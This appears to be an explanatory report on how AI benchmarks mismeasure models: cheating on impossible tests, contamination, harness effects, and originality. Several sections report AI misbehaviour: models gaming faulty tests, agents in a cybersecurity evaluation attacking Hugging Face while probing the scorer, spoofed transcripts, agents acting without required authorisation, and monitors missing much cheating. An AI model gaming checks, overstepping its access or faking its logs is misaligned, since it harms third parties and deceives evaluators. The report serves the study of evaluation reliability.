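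Changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on a different set of single-function problems. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the original, solvable problems, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores, so a developer comparing prompts by those scores would have had no reason to choose the one that nearly eliminated cheating.

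In another comparison, choosing the set-up with the higher score would have meant choosing the one in which models cheated slightly more. Giving models several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average cheating rate on one of the impossible sets from 33% to 38%.

Testers can penalize only the cheating they detect. In the same study, language-model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating on the single-function problems but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

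### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face over several days. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

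If METR is right, the agents put a great deal of effort into understanding the scorer, beyond what the task required. Training that rewards high scores would encourage this, since knowing how a scorer works helps an agent score well. One incident can't show which training rewards produced the behaviour, and investigators had to infer the motive from records that weren't fully reliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Spoofing could also mislead testers who plan to catch cheating by reading an agent's logs.

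### Whether people would accept the work

An honest solution can pass the automatic tests and still not be good enough to use. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 patches from five AI models. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it into the project and, if not, gave the main reason.

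They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate would become an adjusted score of 50%.

The approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the fault or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

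A buyer who relied on maintainers' reviews could also choose a different model than one who relied on automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5, 60 from Claude Opus 4 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the automatic tests barely separated the three models. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Each had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

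Automatic checks can be too strict as well as too lenient. Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they scored results. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it tested them on too narrow a range of inputs. In the web-browser part of OSWorld, a test of using a computer, the scorer relied on details of real websites that later changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

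### Ways to give credit for caution

Testers can design tasks and scoring rules that reward agents for stopping when they have a good reason. AutomationBench-AA's partial-credit rule already does this in part, because an agent that stops early can outscore one that finishes by doing something forbidden.

Giving agents an explicit way to stop can also reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human when they thought the task was faulty. On one of the impossible SWE-bench sets, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Scores on the ordinary tasks dropped slightly, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have a small reason to leave the option out.

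Clarification tasks go further by making a question the correct response. In the booking example, a benchmark could give the point to an agent that asks which card to use before charging anything. It would also need a version in which the customer has named the card, so that an agent can't earn full marks by always asking. The main obstacle is agreeing on when an agent should pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian offer their three categories (missing information, an unconfirmed state and missing approval) as a starting point, but research groups don't yet share a standard. Tests of whether agents stay within their authorised scope face a similar problem.

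Repeated runs can show whether an agent's success was luck. If an agent picks one of the two cards at random, it has a 50% chance of passing the booking task once but a 12.5% chance of passing it three times in a row. An agent that asks can pass every time. Repetition won't expose an agent that always charges the first card on the list, because it will either pass every run or fail every run. Testers can catch that agent only if they also vary which card is correct.

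*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to report alongside accuracy. They cover whether an agent behaves the same way across runs, copes with small changes to a task, fails predictably and avoids severe errors. The Princeton University team reports results from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models in advice on AI agent security drawn from the same research. The agents behaved inconsistently, failed after minor changes in their input and couldn't tell when they were likely to fail.

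According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents kept acting without required authorisation even as their accuracy improved substantially over 18 months. This suggests that choosing agents for accuracy has mostly failed to select agents that stay within their limits. The finding isn't evidence that the more accurate agents overstepped more often.

Repeated runs are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their tests and ran most combinations of model, harness and benchmark only once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. They estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-navigation benchmark would cost about $20,000, so they left that model out.

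## How much high scores owe to recall and to speed

The common complaint that benchmarks reward fast, accurate recall combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that high scorers remember answers instead of working them out, and the other is that tests favour quick answers. The first can be true without any cheating, because a model may owe its score to having read the answers during training.

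### Facts, inference and rules learned during the test

SimpleQA is meant to measure recall of facts, so a model that scores well through recall has earned its score. One of its questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" A model can't reason its way to the answer, Michio Sugeno, if it didn't learn it in training. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the question writers had to choose questions with a single, indisputable answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 answers.

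Questions in Humanity's Last Exam usually require inference as well as facts. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), each has one correct answer, which a model must find without outside tools and typically needs several steps to reach. A much easier, made-up question shows how the two combine. A healthy woman has healthy parents and a brother with cystic fibrosis. Her partner is healthy, and 1 in 25 healthy people in his population carries the faulty gene. How likely is their first child to have the disease? A model has to know that a child must inherit two faulty copies of the gene to have the disease. It then has to work out that the woman has a two-thirds chance of being a carrier, and multiply that by 1/25 for her partner and 1/4 for the child to get 1 in 150.

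The ARC-AGI tests rely as little as possible on stored facts. In ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. If every example shows a shape and its mirror image, the model should produce a mirror image. In ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, the model plays small, turn-based games without instructions and has to discover what its moves do and how to win. One of these games, tu93, takes place in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

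Contamination can let a model recall the answer to a question meant to require inference. The two main ways to detect it are to ask the model to reproduce test material it shouldn't know and to alter the questions so that a memorised answer no longer works.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 software problems and keeping 500. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the slowdown was due to the models or the test.

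At least six engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail.

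These flaws affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

On tasks like these, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that is merely good at programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning recalled from the software's release notes roughly when this parameter had appeared. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field's progress over the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them the model solved from memory.

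OpenAI then tested directly for memorised material. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, human-written fix and tests, and 15 turns to try to get three other models to reproduce the same material. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the changed lines of code and their line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced a fix that OpenAI describes as exact. The model recalled the new condition correctly but placed it too early, before a line that can fill in a missing username, which would have prevented some users from logging in. A model can therefore gain an advantage from remembering only part of a fix.

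All three models had evidently seen at least some of the tasks in training, but the audit doesn't report an overall contamination rate or estimate how much contamination raised scores. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming. That conclusion is reasonable for gains of a few points near 80%, but the audit doesn't show that the much larger gains of earlier years came from memory.

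Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test on which it had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. OpenAI later audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### How much memory adds to a medical exam score

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran a similar memory test on medical exams and compared the results with the models' scores. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Another language model judged whether that question matched the original. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest 9.3%.

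The models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the exams, with a correlation of 0.87. Memory could explain this, but so could ability, because a stronger model is also better at guessing a question from distinctive options.

On multiple-choice questions, each model was on average 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct than on the others. For a model that reconstructs 27% of the questions, removing this advantage would lower the total score by only about two points. Memory may contribute less than this, because easy questions may be easier to reconstruct, or more, because a model may have seen a question and still fail to reproduce it.

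Every model answered most of the exam's questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them. Questions that only the larger of a company's two models got right were less likely than average to be ones that model could reconstruct, so familiar questions don't explain the larger models' lead.

### What happens when the questions change

Scores often drop much more when questions are altered. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. The researchers then gave six models both versions of those 68.

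All six models did worse on the altered version, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops and were the only reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

A model that truly reasons could still do worse when "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option, because it then has to reject every other option rather than just find the best one. Bedi and colleagues are therefore too strict in arguing that such a model should do equally well on both versions. People may also find the changed version harder, but the study had no human test-takers for comparison. A model that had memorised the original answer could also notice that it was missing and choose correctly. The drops show that the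 models relied heavily on having a familiar right answer among the options, but not that they had memorised the exam.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options altogether, and average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, the only models in the study that specialised in medicine, fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. The researchers suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options.

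Their token counts suggest that part of the average drop may also come from the models reasoning less without the options. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question, including the prompt, when it had the options, but only about 180 when it didn't, which leaves little room for reasoning. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions, but this is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. The other models also used fewer tokens without the options.

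The effect also depends heavily on the exam. *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that hiding the answer options cut accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA but by only 3.9% on MedXpertQA, another medical exam.

Some models don't consistently rely on the content of the options. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a study of medical language models, found that shuffling the options changed 59.1% of the tested model's answers. A model that had memorised or worked out the answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list. The tested model chose the first option 45.9% of the time, although that option was correct only 32.2% of the time.

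Entirely new questions avoid the oddities of altered ones. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, gave five recent models 50 questions from a published exam guide and 50 new ones that they wrote themselves and kept private. Accuracy on the new questions was only 1.4 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.1 points lower to 1.3 points higher.

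This is good evidence that the models didn't need to have seen a genetics question to answer it. But overall accuracy was 97.7%, and the models got 88 of the 100 questions right every time. A difference that would appear on harder questions might not show up on a test this easy. The few errors were mostly in multistep probability calculations, like the cystic fibrosis example, and in facts that had changed over time.

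In medicine, the evidence suggests that memory of specific questions adds a few points at most to a model's score, while the multiple-choice format adds many more. A hospital has more reason to worry about the format, because doctors treating patients aren't given four answers to choose from.

### Progress on puzzles that models haven't seen

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning models did much better on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

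Part of that improvement may have come from practice. The foundation, which designs the tests, gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stands for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the tests use for those numbers. The foundation believes developers' models had trained on many ARC-like tasks, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the correct solutions. A model trained on millions of these puzzles may have seen something close to any new one.

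ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Twenty-five of its games are public, but the official scores come from private games designed to be different. At launch in March 2026, the top score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring rule partly explains why that number was so low. For each level, it divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating the human is capped. People can solve all the games in the sense that at least two of ten testers finished each one, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

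In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for six reasoning-effort settings, along with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
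| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The Standard harness lets the model carry notes through the game, but the model has to choose what to write in them. Every company's model gets the same simple interface, so Astra's 62.7% reflects the model alone and can be compared fairly with rivals' scores. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own models. Astra's 99.9% with this harness therefore reflects the model and OpenAI's memory system together, a combination closer to what a customer uses.

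Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and admits that it had published the same misleading comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

Astra can't have recalled the rules of private games unless some had leaked. It may have practised on similar games, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper had warned that developers could generate large numbers of them. But that practice would have had to carry over to games whose designers had tried to make them unlike any others. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, whereas a model that relied on trial and error would have needed more.

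In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that models could reason well only in fields where they already had enough knowledge. The September result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that view. The foundation doesn't consider Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

The evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion but is less independent. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems written for the test and mostly unpublished. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so this score is less convincing than one on problems the company had never seen. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem with no known solution for the model to recall.

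### Whether tests limit time

Exam designers distinguish between speeded tests and power tests, though most school exams are a mixture of the two. In a speeded test, such as 100 simple sums in two minutes, the questions are easy but time is short, so the score depends on how many a candidate can finish. In a power test, candidates have plenty of time, and their scores depend on how difficult a question they can answer.

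Most AI benchmarks are closer to power tests, although some limit other resources.

| Test | What it limits | How it treats time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original procedure | Working: the model must choose a letter at once | Doesn't count it |
| SimpleQA | Nothing beyond the model's own settings | Doesn't count it |
| WebArena | Number of steps | Doesn't count it |
| ARC-AGI-3 preview, 2025 | Hours, and moves per second | Stops after 8 hours |
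| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Moves on each level | Doesn't count it |
| Artificial Analysis index | Varies by test | Reports it separately from the score |

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models in the ARC-AGI-3 preview had eight hours for three games and could make ten moves a second, which allowed up to 96,000 moves per game. The full version ends a level once a model has made five times as many moves as a human needed. A model that wins on its last permitted move gets only 4% for that level, so the limit barely affects scores and mainly saves the testers money. Only moves in the game count, so a model loses no points for writing thousands of words of reasoning before each one.

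Cost can act as a limit even when it isn't part of the scoring rule. The ARC Prize Foundation says testing a leading model on the full ARC-AGI-3 set costs tens of thousands of dollars. It also limits the computing power entrants can use in its prize competitions on the website Kaggle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

METR's time horizons can give the wrong impression here, because the hours are those that skilled people need, not the time the model took.

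### Why slow answers started to score higher

Under MMLU's original procedure, a model had to choose a letter without first working anything out in writing, whether the question asked for the name of a capital city or the answer to a physics problem. Researchers found in 2022 that models did better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers later trained models to do this without being told to, starting with OpenAI's o1.

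Writing out its steps lets a model build on earlier results and notice and correct mistakes. In the cystic fibrosis question, a model that has written "two-thirds" can use that number in the next calculation instead of having to produce 1 in 150 in one step. If a scoring rule looks only at the final answer, the model loses no points for the extra text and may gain some by answering more accurately.

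Reasoning for longer helps much less when a model lacks the facts. On SimpleQA in 2024, the reasoning model o1-preview was only 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, and the smaller o1-mini did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. These models differ in other ways too, but the small gaps fit the idea that a model can't deduce a fact it doesn't know, such as the name of an award winner.

On tests that require inference, more reasoning effort can raise scores a lot. Raising Astra's effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points to its ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness. Published rankings usually use the highest effort setting, so a model's score often reflects how much computation the developer or tester was willing to pay for, as well as how good the model is.

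### When more reasoning doesn't help

ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases. On the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to high added 16 points, but the next two increases added only eight in total. On the Provider Adapter harness, more effort made almost no difference because Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no reasoning effort.

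On the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). ARC Prize doesn't explain why, and one model's scores on one test aren't enough to tell whether this is common.

More text doesn't always mean more useful reasoning, either. In July, OpenAI found that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest parts of its history. The model had to work out the game again each turn, so much of its reasoning was repetition. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text the model wrote fell to about a sixth. Something similar may explain why Astra's runs cost the least at maximum effort in both harnesses, since a model that plans better needs fewer moves.

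Extra reasoning can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* found that accuracy was 5.7% lower when medical models reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The paper ruled out the explanation that the scoring program had trouble finding answers in longer replies, since the share of replies it couldn't read rose by only 0.7 percentage points.

It is hard to isolate the effect of answer length by comparing different models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, Qwen 3.5 9B used 17.6 million tokens on the multiple-choice questions, more than three times as many as GPT-5.6 Luna, but was less accurate on three of the four exams. The smaller model probably needed more working because it was weaker. Comparing long and short answers from the same model has a similar problem, because models tend to write more on hard questions, which they are also more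 likely to get wrong. The best evidence comes from running one model on the same questions at several effort settings, as ARC Prize did.

### Slow reasoning and cautious reasoning

Many older tests rewarded fast, accurate recall. MMLU, for example, originally required models to answer without working through the questions first, and many of its questions tested factual knowledge. Current leading tests still reward accuracy, but most don't reward speed, and those that don't limit working often favour the model that uses more computation. Recall also matters less than it did. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, the one test that consists mainly of factual questions has 15% of the weight. Memory can still raise scores on the other tests if their tasks are public, as it did on SWE-bench Verified.

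The move to slower tests hasn't necessarily helped cautious models. A model that spends ten minutes on a problem may use the time to check its steps, which is one part of caution and often improves the score. It may also reason its way to a wrong answer and state it with full confidence. In the genetics study, all five models ran in their reasoning modes and none declined a question, though the prompt told them to give only a letter, which left them no obvious way to express doubt. On each of the five questions that more than one model got wrong, those models all chose the same wrong option, so asking a second model could have given false reassurance.

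A model that reasons at length can be more or less willing to admit doubt than one that doesn't. In AbstentionBench's two pairs of models, the reasoning models abstained less well than their counterparts, but on SimpleQA, o1-mini left far more questions unanswered than GPT-4o mini did. A buyer who wants a cautious model therefore can't assume that a slower, reasoning model will be cautious, and has to check how often it admits doubt when it would otherwise be wrong.

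## Whether tests with known answers select against originality

Originality here means producing a valid answer that is new, which is easy to confuse with variety or style. Suppose a model writes fifty metaphors about time. If all fifty compare time to a river in different words, only the style varies. If some compare it to a thief or a candle instead, the set has variety, but writers have long used all three comparisons. A metaphor would be original only if the comparison were apt and no one had made it before.

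Judges can also mistake an unfamiliar answer for an original one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had published and Bloom had missed.

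### What an answer key can reward

If a test question is which number comes after 2, 4 and 8, the answer key will probably have 16, because each number is double the one before. But 14 also fits, because 2, 4, 8 and 14 are the largest numbers of regions into which one, two, three and four circles can divide a flat surface. A model that answers 14 and explains this gets zero, the same as a model that picks a wrong number at random.

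Careful question writers avoid such unfair zeros by asking only questions with one indisputable answer, as in SimpleQA. But those questions leave no room for an original answer, so they can't reward one either.

Automatic checks leave more room for original solutions. Unit tests are short programs that check what a piece of code does. They pass any solution that behaves as required, however unusual, unless they demand details that the task never mentioned. Similarly, a proof checker accepts any valid proof. For example, Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof against fixed rules. Testers therefore don't need to know a proof themselves and can set problems that nobody has solved.

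These checks still can't reward a new question, because the tester has to write down the statement before the model starts work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a checker that accepts only a proof of the exact statement given or of its negation. A model that noticed a deeper question and answered it instead would score zero. The checks also can't measure which statements matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the institute relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort another set of open problems by significance.

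### One try or many

Most scores depend on whether a model is right on its first try, a measure called pass@1. Pass@k instead counts a problem as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose model A always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves each task 30% of the time.

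| Tries allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% |

A buyer who looks only at first tries will choose A, although B can sometimes solve every task that A always fails.

B's wider reach is useful when someone can recognise a right answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can run B ten times and keep any proof that passes. A patient asking about a dose can't tell which of ten answers is right, so is better off with A.

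A model's reach is the set of problems it can solve at all. A high pass@k doesn't always indicate reach, since blind guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@10 of 94%. Reach is different from originality, but a model can't produce a new proof beyond its reach, so training that narrows reach could also make original work less likely.

### Whether training on checkable answers narrows reach

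Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of such narrowing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The trained versions did better on the first try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models overtook them. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. A developer who kept the version with the best first-try score would have kept one that solved fewer problems when given many tries.

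Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already within the base models' reach. Part of their evidence is that a base model was likely to write the same solutions as its trained version, but they checked this on only two problems.

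*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the hardest problems contribute little to training. In a common method, the model tries each problem several times, and training favours the tries that score above the group's average. If every try fails, all the scores equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight tries has only a 0.8% chance of including a success. Training also strengthens solutions the model already finds often, and rarer ones can disappear.

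The same arithmetic suggests why longer training might help. If the model's chances stayed the same, 100 such groups would have a 55% chance of including at least one success for training to reinforce. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues for a similar pattern, in which early training can narrow reach and prolonged training widens it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a prolonged training method, kept extending reach on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but its gains levelled off on others.

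Other researchers have found gains that are hard to explain as better use of old solutions. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images learned to solve mazes. On mazes with two turns, the base model solved none even with 512 tries, while the trained model succeeded about 10% of the time. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which players combine given numbers to make a target, such as 38 from 3, 5 and 7 (5 × 7 + 3). After training, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised with, and problems that required a calculation with a structure they had never practised.

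These models may have learned to combine skills they already had. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence for that but says it is unclear whether such training can teach completely new skills. Combining old skills could be enough for some original work, since a new proof may need only a new combination of known methods.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as wider reach. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as the trained model being able to solve at least one problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of tries. No experiment can run unlimited tries, and a trained model can meet this definition even if it loses more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that after training, the model could solve some problems that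 the base model had failed in 256 tries, but could no longer solve a larger number of others, so the total hid the gains.

One team has used this kind of test to decide whether to keep training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that its base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries and the trained version solved 19. The trained version solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. The team acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that it hadn't tried ProRL, the kind of training most likely to have given a different result.

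In Cai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models, but it also gave the models worked solutions from a teacher. Ordinary training on checkable answers therefore seems to leave the range of mathematics problems that small models can solve in many attempts about the same or narrower. This result may not apply to the much larger models that leading developers train.

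### How similar models' answers are

Many requests, such as those for a slogan or a story, have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chats and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were by converting each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and comparing the lists, with identical answers scoring 1.

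In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth, although both were from the Qwen family.

For comparison, the paper gives a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this baseline makes ordinary answers look too similar, because two answers to the same request share a topic and format. It found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8.

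This shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Pairs of answers in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

People might choose the river just as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither paper has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from online workers for one but suspected that language models had written most of them.

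They also showed that a model's answers can become more varied without clearly containing more ideas. Telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one measure of variety. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

Neither study tested whether benchmarks cause this sameness, but Jiang and colleagues found one way they could contribute. Language-model judges matched human ratings less closely when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. A leaderboard that uses such judges may favour one taste over equally good alternatives.

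### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems allow a more direct test of originality. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose from the 652 still open on his website. He looked for problems difficult and interesting enough that a human's solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

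Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra solved three more problems in further attempts, often with larger budgets. These solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so even these attempts would have failed under the limit of $300 per problem used for Astra's official score. Astra's attempts used more than $220,000 of computing in total and solved five problems.

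Requiring a Lean proof can also hide original work. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model with such a proof could easily run out of money before finishing the Lean version, and would then score zero.

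By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science.

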